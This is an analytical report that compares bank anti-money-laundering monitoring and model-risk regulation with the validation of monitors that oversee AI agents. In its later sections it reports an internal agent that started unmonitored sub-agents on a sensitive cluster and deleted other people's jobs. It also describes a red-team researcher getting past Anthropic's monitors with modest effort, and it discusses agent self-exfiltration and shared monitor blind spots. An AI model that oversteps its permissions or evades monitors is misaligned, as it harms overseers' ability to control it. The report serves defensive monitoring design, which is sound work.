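On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that it also supersedes the 2021 statement, which has no separate successor. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but the agencies now put less weight on whether validators are organizationally separate from developers and more on how rigorous the review is.

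The new guidance is also not enforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion.

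The definition of a model is also narrower. The OCC now defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use don't count as models. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving." The table applies these definitions to four ways of raising an alert. The classification is this report's interpretation, not the agencies' own.

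| Method | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| AND rule with thresholds chosen by judgment | Probably not, because it is a deterministic rule |
| AND rule with thresholds from a statistical model of customers | Arguable, because statistical theory underlies the design |
| Logistic regression that weighs two signals | Yes, if it is complex enough |
| Language model that reads transcripts | No, because it is generative AI |

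A bank that combined a simple AND rule with a language-model monitor could therefore fall outside the guidance, while a bank that fed the same two signals into a regression might fall inside it. This difference doesn't reflect how much checking each method needs, since a regression is fairly easy to inspect and a language model is the hardest of the four. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer, but that doesn't reduce the testing it needs. TD Bank's rule for Zelle payments was consistent but badly matched to the payments it monitored.

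The agencies excluded generative AI, but that doesn't mean they consider it safe. They plan to request information on how banks use it, and Orrick advises banks to apply their broader risk controls to it until then. The law requires banks to report suspicious activity whichever monitoring method they use.

### New York's Part 504

New York sets its own binding requirements in Part 504, a regulation of the state's Department of Financial Services. Part 504 applies to banks chartered under New York law and to branches and agencies of foreign banks. It took effect in January 2017, according to KPMG (2017).

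According to *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021), a bank must document each scenario's assumptions, parameters and thresholds, and have a written procedure for investigating alerts and deciding which ones lead to a report. It must also test the program end to end before and after launch, including data mapping, transaction coding, data input and the logic of the scenarios.

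Checking the data is clerical work, but it determines whether the scenarios receive the right payments. If a bank's software coded a cash deposit as an internal transfer, the deposit would never reach the cash rules, however carefully the bank had tuned them. The bank can catch this before launch by testing with invented transactions, but it still needs to test after launch because live data may contain codes that the testers did not anticipate.

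Every year the board or a senior compliance officer must also certify that the bank complies. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the state first proposed making the compliance officer personally liable, but the final rule requires certification only to the best of the signer's belief. The American Bankers Association had objected that compliance officers would be answering for things outside their control. KPMG warned that signers still take a significant risk if the data behind the certificate are incomplete or the system is faulty.

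The certificate gives a named person a reason to ask awkward questions. U.S. Bank's board, for example, might have asked about the alert caps if it had been required to certify the program. But the phrase "to the best of their belief" also protects a signer who never asked.

Part 504 appears to be current. The legal publisher Justia includes it in a copy of the state's regulations that runs to March 2024, and the April 2026 changes concerned only federal guidance. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's survey of the third quarter of 2026, lists no change to Part 504.

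### FinCEN's proposal and the burden of validation

Ten days before the new model guidance, FinCEN proposed a rule that would change how the government judges anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) separates design failures, such as leaving a product out of the risk assessment, from operating failures, such as not running the program as written. If a bank had designed its program properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to operate it.

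Banks would still need independent testing by people with no role in the program and no conflict of interest. But testers would have to use objective criteria and could not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. This could make it harder for them to object to a bad threshold that the bank had justified on paper. They could still object to a shortage of staff, because they would also test whether the bank had given the program enough resources.

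The proposal also addresses the industry's complaint that validating anti-money-laundering systems as models is inappropriate and burdensome. FinCEN wrote that it shares these concerns and invited comments. The complaint has some merit, because a bank has a reason to leave a poor threshold alone if every change requires a long validation. But U.S. Bank's problem was that it ignored its test results, not that it had too many. Regulators could reasonably cut paperwork for small changes while keeping the sampling that shows what a scenario misses.

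The rule was not yet final on October 26, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Neither was a matching rule that the Federal Reserve proposed in July.

Agent developers would feel the burden more than banks do, because they replace their models so often. The 2026 guidance sensibly recommends matching the effort to how complex a model is and how much depends on it. A monitor that controls whether commands run in production would get a full validation after each major change, while one that only sorts transcripts for a research project could get a light check.

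### A validation file for an agent monitor

A developer could keep the same kinds of evidence in a single file, with five parts.

| Part | Closest bank requirement | What the developer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tests of data mapping and input | Every route through which agents act, and the share of traffic the monitor examines on each |
| Reasons for each rule | Documented assumptions and thresholds | The harm the rule targets, why it needs one signal or both, and what it will miss |
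| Test results | Outcomes analysis | Misses and false alarms for each type of harm, with the number of cases |
| Change log | Testing before and after launch | Versions of the agent, the monitor and the filters, with results before and after each change |
| Outside review | Independent testing and certification | Who reviewed the monitor, what they could see, what they disputed and who signed |

The reasons matter most for rules that require several conditions at once, because each added condition makes the rule miss some cases it would otherwise catch. Suppose a rule raises an alert when an agent deletes shared data that the user did not name. The entry would give the purpose of the second condition, which is to avoid alerts on routine deletions, and the assumption behind it, which is that users name the right data. It would also list the case the rule misses, where a user names the wrong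 database, and the severity floor that should catch it. A validator can then test the assumption by sampling deletion requests and counting how often the user named the wrong data.

### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers that block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

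A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent flagged exchanges to review. The platforms therefore produced no alerts, just as they would have if nobody had misused them.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but only about harm that Sonnet 5 can recognize. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

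The gap also undermined a published assessment. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" without considering the feedback platforms. In August the company revised that rating to "low".

In FinCEN's terms, this was a failure of design, because the risk assessment left out the platforms, and of operation, because the setting disabled safeguards that should have been running. Better tests of the classifiers would not have found either problem, just as they would not have found TD Bank's unmonitored payments.

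The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day and the classifiers examined none of them, so comparing the two totals would have exposed the gap. A developer can count what its models process and what its monitors examine, and investigate any difference. It can also send a harmless test message through each platform every day and check that it triggers an alert. Comparing totals is the stronger check, because a developer can send test messages only through platforms it remembers to list.

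Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents had a similar gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) describes an incident from the company's August report. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and they too ran without monitoring or permission checks. Staff noticed only because the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

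Coverage should be reported separately for each kind of traffic. In April 2026, one of Anthropic's monitors sampled some kinds of internal traffic at more than a hundred times the rate of others, so an average would have described none of them well.

### What 9 misses in 52 can establish

Auto mode's classifier missed about 9 of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. A validation file should record the two counts as well as the percentage, because they determine how much the percentage can prove. For x misses in n cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

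[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives a miss rate between 9.4% and 29.7%. The test shows that the classifier catches most actions of this kind but still misses a substantial share. It can't distinguish a classifier that misses one in ten from one that misses one in four. If a developer had promised a miss rate below 20%, the test couldn't show whether the promise was kept. If the observed miss rate stayed at 17%, the developer would need about 850 cases to show that the true rate was below 20%.

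Dividing the cases by type of harm makes the problem worse. Suppose the 52 cases consisted of 13 each of deletions, leaked data, misused credentials and bypassed reviews. If the classifier caught all 13 deletions, its true miss rate for deletions could still plausibly be as high as 21%. The classifier would have to catch 59 out of 59 deletions to bring that limit down to 5%.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the sample probably contains too few cases of hidden harm. More cases from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting that shortage.

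### Results by type of harm

The closest published match to the rest of the file is in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, which gives separate results for two versions of the offline monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. The later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
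| Real internal transcripts of recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Medium-effort attacks by a METR researcher | 5 of 10 strategies | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| The researcher's best attack | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

An average of these rows would mean little, because the monitor caught every synthetic example but almost never caught the best attack by a skilled person. Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to find and use such an attack without help. That may be right, but it is a judgment about the models, not a test result for the monitor. The real transcripts most resemble everyday harm, but there were only seven. The monitor caught five, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

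These results cover only the first stage. An alert also has to survive the filters that follow, and a person has to recognize the problem. Suppose a monitor examines 80% of traffic and flags 90% of the harm in it, a second stage keeps 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. The whole system then catches

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 52%

A developer that published only the 90% figure for the first stage would make its monitoring look far better than it is. GovAI therefore recommends reporting how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

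Anthropic has tested the second stage on a small scale. It planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. According to Zvi, later figures in the August report show that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of the tests. It might still be useful to a team that can read only 50 transcripts a week, since even a filter that lost half the harmful cases would make the odds that a surviving flag was genuine about 90 times higher. But the developer would need to know which cases the filter discards, because reviewers will never see a kind of harm that it always removes.

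The people who review flags need testing too. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Recording what changed

The change between the two versions in the table would also be a useful entry in a change log. Letting the monitor reason first improved two of the results but roughly tripled the flags on ordinary traffic. The drop from six to five real transcripts is a single case and could easily be chance.

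The gain against METR's attacks probably overstates the improvement. The researcher developed most of them by trial and error against the earlier version, so they exploited its particular weaknesses. To compare the versions fairly, a developer needs some tests that nobody has used to build or attack either one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends holding back tests in this way for Anthropic's wider assessments of its models' alignment.

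Small test sets make it hard to confirm any improvement. Suppose a new version of auto mode's classifier caught four of the nine actions the old one missed, and still caught everything the old one did. If the two versions were really equally good, four differences would all favor the same version one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence of progress. Six fixes with no new misses would meet the usual 5% significance threshold.

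A log should also include small adjustments. As of April, Anthropic regularly updated its second-stage filters without measuring how many genuine cases each update lost. Each update seems harmless because it removes a familiar kind of false alarm, but together the updates can lose many genuine cases, and without a test after each one, nobody will know which update caused the loss. Software could automatically rerun a fixed set of planted transcripts after each update with few resources.

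### Who checks the file?

METR has carried out the broadest outside review of agent monitoring so far. It examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, with access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality, and a determined adversary could disable or fool them.

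Part of the evidence came from the METR researcher whose attacks appear in the table. The researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile agent and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard. The monitors did not read the researcher's notes, and would have caught the plan almost at once if they had. An agent has to plan in a chain of thought, which the monitors do read.

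That conclusion holds only while the models' reasoning remains readable, so it may not apply to models like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. An outside review should state which models it covers and expire when the developer replaces them.

Anthropic reported that the exercise found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Zvi points out that this is less comforting than it sounds, since it means the company already had worse ones.

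METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risk. It read the unredacted text, asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, and graded each disagreement as minor, significant or critical. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind several claims. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, which resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR also advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly all of internal use.

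This is effective challenge of the kind the 2011 guidance described. The important difference is that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it only had METR reword one minor issue. A bank has no such power over its examiners, and hiding information from them is itself an offense. In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to settle New York's charge that it had withheld information from investigators, separate from any penalty for its money-laundering controls.

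Anthropic also had a Claude model review its August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review disclosed the model's conflict of interest, criticized one section as more reassuring than the record supported, and objected that the company had redacted an important incident in full. Anthropic published these criticisms. A review like this is easy to repeat after every change, but it isn't independent, because the developer trained the reviewer. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of these reports but had not done so.

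Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete validation file would describe every known weakness of the monitor. Anthropic keeps such details out of its public reports, partly so that future models don't learn them in training. A developer could publish the coverage figures, test counts and dates of changes, and show the weaknesses only to reviewers. The reviewers would then need the right to publish their conclusions, and the developer could remove sensitive details but not block the review. METR is aiming for that arrangement in its future work.

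## Is bank monitoring effective enough to copy?

Bank monitoring is expensive and may stop very little crime, so developers who borrow its methods could be copying a failure. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder. They did find that the system helps the authorities pursue criminal enterprises.

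### How much money and how many reports?

EU authorities recover very little criminal money. *Criminal asset recovery in the EU*, a survey by the EU's police agency, Europol, found that they froze or seized an average of €2.4 billion a year from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated €1.2 billion a year. The confiscated amount is about 1.1% of the estimated €110 billion that crime in the EU brings in each year. A 2023 Europol announcement, *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy*, put the captured share below 2%.

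Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives a harsher assessment. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities worldwide intercept $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol also warns that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive."

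The size of the criminal economy is the least certain number in these estimates. Europol's €110 billion equals 0.9% of the EU's GDP, but the same survey cites a UN estimate of 3.6% for the world. If the UN's percentage applied to the EU, the confiscated share would fall from 1.1% to about 0.3%, with no change in the amount confiscated.

Investigators also don't follow up on most reports. Among the large US banks that kept track, the Bank Policy Institute found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. In Germany, the authorities received 337,186 such reports in one year and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement, according to *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. Feedback showed that 95% of the resulting cases closed without a prosecution.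 If that feedback was representative, fewer than 1% of the reports led to a prosecution.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, the office that audits US federal programs for Congress, seems more favorable. More than 72% of the staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations, most often to find new suspects or expand a case. This is consistent with the 4% figure, because most investigators can use some reports even if most reports go unused. GAO's figure also includes the use of routine reports on large cash transactions. The 4% figure leaves out investigators who find a report in the government's database and never contact the bank. In 2018, agencies searched that database in connection with about 133,000 cases.

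The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. That is $3,750 for each of their 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly $94,000 for each report that drew a follow-up. But the money also paid for identity checks, cash reports and much else. At the 11 banks GAO studied, reporting accounted for only 28% of compliance costs on average. Total compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

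### Why the figures don't isolate monitoring

Flagging a payment is only the first step in recovering laundered money. Suppose monitoring flags half of all laundered money, banks report 80% of what it flags, police pursue 10% of what banks report, and courts confiscate half of that. The authorities then recover 2%. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 4%, because the authorities would still confiscate just 5% of what banks report. A low recovery rate can therefore occur whether monitoring is good or bad.

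Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, matched reports filed in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. In their initial analysis, more reports went with more convictions, with diminishing returns. But reports per person rose by almost 240% on average over the period, and convictions tended to rise too, so the two could have risen together without one causing the other. Once they compared each country with itself and allowed for a common trend over time, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

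That result weakens the case for filing more reports, but it doesn't show that reports are useless, because a count of laundering convictions leaves out cases where a report helped convict someone of drug trafficking.

Deterrence makes effectiveness even harder to judge, because successful deterrence leaves nothing to recover. Suppose a gang has $100 million and would put it all through banks if nobody were watching. With monitoring, it keeps $60 million in cash, and the authorities confiscate $1 million of the rest. The recovery rate is 1%, yet monitoring has affected $61 million. If the gang instead uses the $60 million to buy property through a dealer who asks no questions, the recovery rate is still 1%, but monitoring has only moved the laundering of that money elsewhere.

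Whether monitoring deters the original crime depends partly on how useful the money is without laundering. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models this by including the value of spending or investing unlaundered money. For example, a dealer who can live comfortably on cash loses little when laundering becomes harder.

Poor execution could also explain the results. The United States pressed other countries to adopt these controls but left lawyers and real estate professionals out of its own, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), a summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review. Large banks such as U.S. Bank and TD Bank have also repeatedly broken the rules. These failures are much stronger evidence about how governments and banks ran the system than about whether a properly run scenario detects laundering.

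So the banks' record gives developers no reason to expect that similar monitoring would make agents safe. It is weaker evidence against practices such as below-the-line testing, which can show what a rule misses whether or not anyone is later imprisoned. A developer that punished its monitoring team only for misses could also expect too many low-value reports. Jensen, Hansen and Rose describe an economic model in which heavy fines for failing to report lead banks to file so many low-value reports that the useful ones are hard to find.

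### Should banks move beyond rules?

The Wolfsberg Group thinks banks are measuring the wrong things. It argues that, to satisfy supervisors, banks keep rules that almost never lead to an escalation, report whatever they can't fully explain, and judge their monitoring by the number of alerts and reports. It wants them to ask how useful their reports are to law enforcement, drop unproductive rules and use more information about customers, such as the devices they log in from. It also argues that the usual form of below-the-line testing, such as lowering a threshold by 10%, is unlikely to reveal much, and that banks should use these reviews to try entirely different detection methods.

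The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) accepts that a new system may miss some activity the old one would have reported, provided it finds better leads.

The group's members pay for monitoring, so they have an interest in doing less of it, but their complaint about counting reports is still convincing. Their preference for focusing on risks that have already occurred over theoretical ones is harder to apply to agents, even though the group advises banks to keep testing whatever they stop monitoring. A rule that flags an agent copying itself to an outside server might never raise an alert, but a developer shouldn't wait for an escape before deciding to keep it. Rules that produce nothing useful are better candidates for removal when they guard against minor harms.

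Rules are also easier for people to interpret and explain, as the group itself acknowledges. Jensen and Iosifidis agree, though they call rules inefficient. If a rule flags any command that deletes 50 or more files, a reviewer knows why the alert exists, and a tester can check the threshold with two commands, one deleting 49 files and the other 50. A language model might classify the same deletion differently after a small change in the user's wording, so testing it takes many more cases.

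Explaining a machine-learning model's output afterward only partly closes this gap. According to the article from INFORMS, the standard techniques list which inputs mattered most to the model, and a nontechnical investigator will struggle to use such a list. The article suggests that banks instead decide in advance which red flags each model should look for.

The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining rules for well-defined risks, models trained on past investigations with clear outcomes, and models that detect unusual patterns where nobody yet knows what to look for. Agent developers can divide the work similarly. Ordinary code can recognize a mass deletion, while a language model judges whether the user authorized it.

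### Blocking an action before it happens

The Wolfsberg Group suggests that a bank whose alerts about certain shell companies prove valuable could hold similar payments until someone has reviewed them, instead of only reviewing payments afterward. Holding or blocking an AI agent's actions is already routine.

Blocking needs its own cutoff on the combined score, because a wrong block has a different cost from an unnecessary review. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it runs, and c the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. If a block prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

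p > c / (L + c)

If an action could cause a $10,000 loss and wrongly blocking it would cost $1 in delay, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above about 0.01%. If the block would delay an urgent repair and cost $500, the cutoff rises to 4.8%. In the earlier example, a $20 review of the same action broke even at 0.25%. The blocking cutoff can therefore be lower or higher than the review cutoff, depending on what the agent is doing.

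Blocking also removes evidence about whether the monitor's scores are accurate. If the monitor stops every action with a high score, the developer never sees how many would have done damage, so the high scores, which matter most, are the hardest to check. Running a sample of the blocked commands in an isolated copy of the workspace would recover some of that evidence.

### Replaying a run

A developer that has saved the files and the conversation can often restart an agent from just before the suspicious step and change one fact to see what it does. A bank can't rerun a customer's month that way. The Wolfsberg Group asks only that banks be told whether the government forwarded each of their reports to law enforcement.

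A replay can show directly whether the command destroys anything, which informs the action signal. To test intent, the developer can change what the agent knows. For example, if an agent searched for other credentials after a login error, the developer can restart it with an explicit instruction to use only its own. If it now stops and asks for help, it probably misunderstood its limits the first time. If it keeps searching, a misunderstanding is much less likely, and the case deserves a higher intent score.

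Developers can therefore base the weights in a combined score partly on outcomes they have checked, whereas a bank has to rely on its investigators' opinions. The weight on harm will still be more reliable than the weight on intent, because the results of an experiment like the one with the credentials can be interpreted in more than one way.

A single replay proves little, since a model given the same input may act differently each time. If the agent repeats the harmful step in 10% of replays, five replays will all look harmless 59% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the step again requires 29 replays. Outside services may also have changed since the original run, and the agent may notice it is being tested.

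### Many copies of one model

Launderers are separate people, even when they work in networks, and catching one doesn't change how the others behave. Agents running the same model are more like one customer with a million accounts. A fault that appears in one session in 100,000 will appear about 100 times in ten million sessions, across unrelated users.

A combined score that treats each session separately can miss a fault that produces only weak signals in each one. Suppose a certain mixture of signals, too weak to trigger an alert, normally appears in 10 of every million sessions, and after a new release it appears in 30. No single session stands out, but if the sessions were independent, chance would produce such a jump less than once in a million times. Developers should also raise alerts on counts across sessions, and base the severity on the total harm the fault could do in all of them.

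Shared faults also make test results less certain than they look. If n test cases come in groups of k similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent cases. If 52 harmful actions came from 13 sessions with four actions each, and r were 0.5, they would be worth about 21. The confidence interval would be correspondingly wider.

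The same similarity makes repairs far more effective than in banking. When a developer fixes a fault in the model, that corrects every copy, whereas a bank that closes one launderer's account still has to find the next.

### Monitors that resemble the agent

A bank's software has nothing in common with the launderers it looks for, although launderers can read published lists of red flags and adapt. AI developers, by contrast, often use one model to monitor another from the same family, as Anthropic does when Claude reviews transcripts of Claude agents. If both models have learned the same mistaken belief, such as that a certain command is harmless, the monitor will approve the agent's mistake.

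The evidence that a monitor is easier to mislead when it resembles the agent is suggestive at best. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the misled monitor was the same small model as the agent, without the extra training. But a more capable monitor resisted, so the first monitor may have been misled because of its limited ability rather than its resemblance to the agent.

A shared blind spot would do the most damage to an OR rule. With the earlier example's miss rates of 20% and 10%, both signals would miss only 2% of harmful actions if their errors were independent. But if the same model produces both signals, and 5% of harmful actions fall in a blind spot where it always fails, both signals miss about 5.8%, assuming the same individual miss rates and independent errors elsewhere. Adding a third signal from the same model can't bring that below 5%.

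At least one part of the combined score should therefore come from something other than a similar model, such as code that counts deleted files, because its output doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. A model from another developer may also help, though it was probably trained on much of the same text.

### Which banking practices transfer?

Developers can copy, without changes, the practices that don't depend on who or what the bank is watching. They should not copy practices that failed in banks too or that depend on someone else to finish the work.

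| Banking practice | Does it transfer? | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the reasons for each rule and threshold | Unchanged | A validator needs the same record |
| Checking that all activity reaches the monitor | Unchanged | Missing records hide payments and agent actions alike |
| Conjunctive rules | With changes | Add floors so that one strong signal is enough |
| Ranking alerts by risk | With changes | Rate urgency separately from suspected bad intent |
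| Customer segments | With changes | Group sessions by task and permissions |
| Percentile thresholds | With changes | Keep the old threshold until a new model has been compared with the old one |
| Below-the-line testing | With changes | Sample cases where only one signal fired, and plant harmful ones |
| Look-back windows | With changes | Keep running totals across sessions and sub-agents |
| Review after the event | With changes | Block irreversible actions first |
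| Closing low-risk alerts automatically | With changes | Sample the closed alerts, and don't rely on a similar model to check them |
| Independent validation | With changes | Repeat it for each major model release, and use replays |
| Yearly certification by a named person | With changes | Tie it to model releases as well as the calendar |
| Relying on secret thresholds | Not at all | Agents can learn from refusals and published rules |
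| Permanent caps on alerts | Not at all | They hid known misses at U.S. Bank |
| Judging monitoring by the number of reports | Not at all | It rewards volume over useful findings |
| Leaving the investigation to the authorities | Not at all | The developer has the transcripts and is the one who can fix the model |
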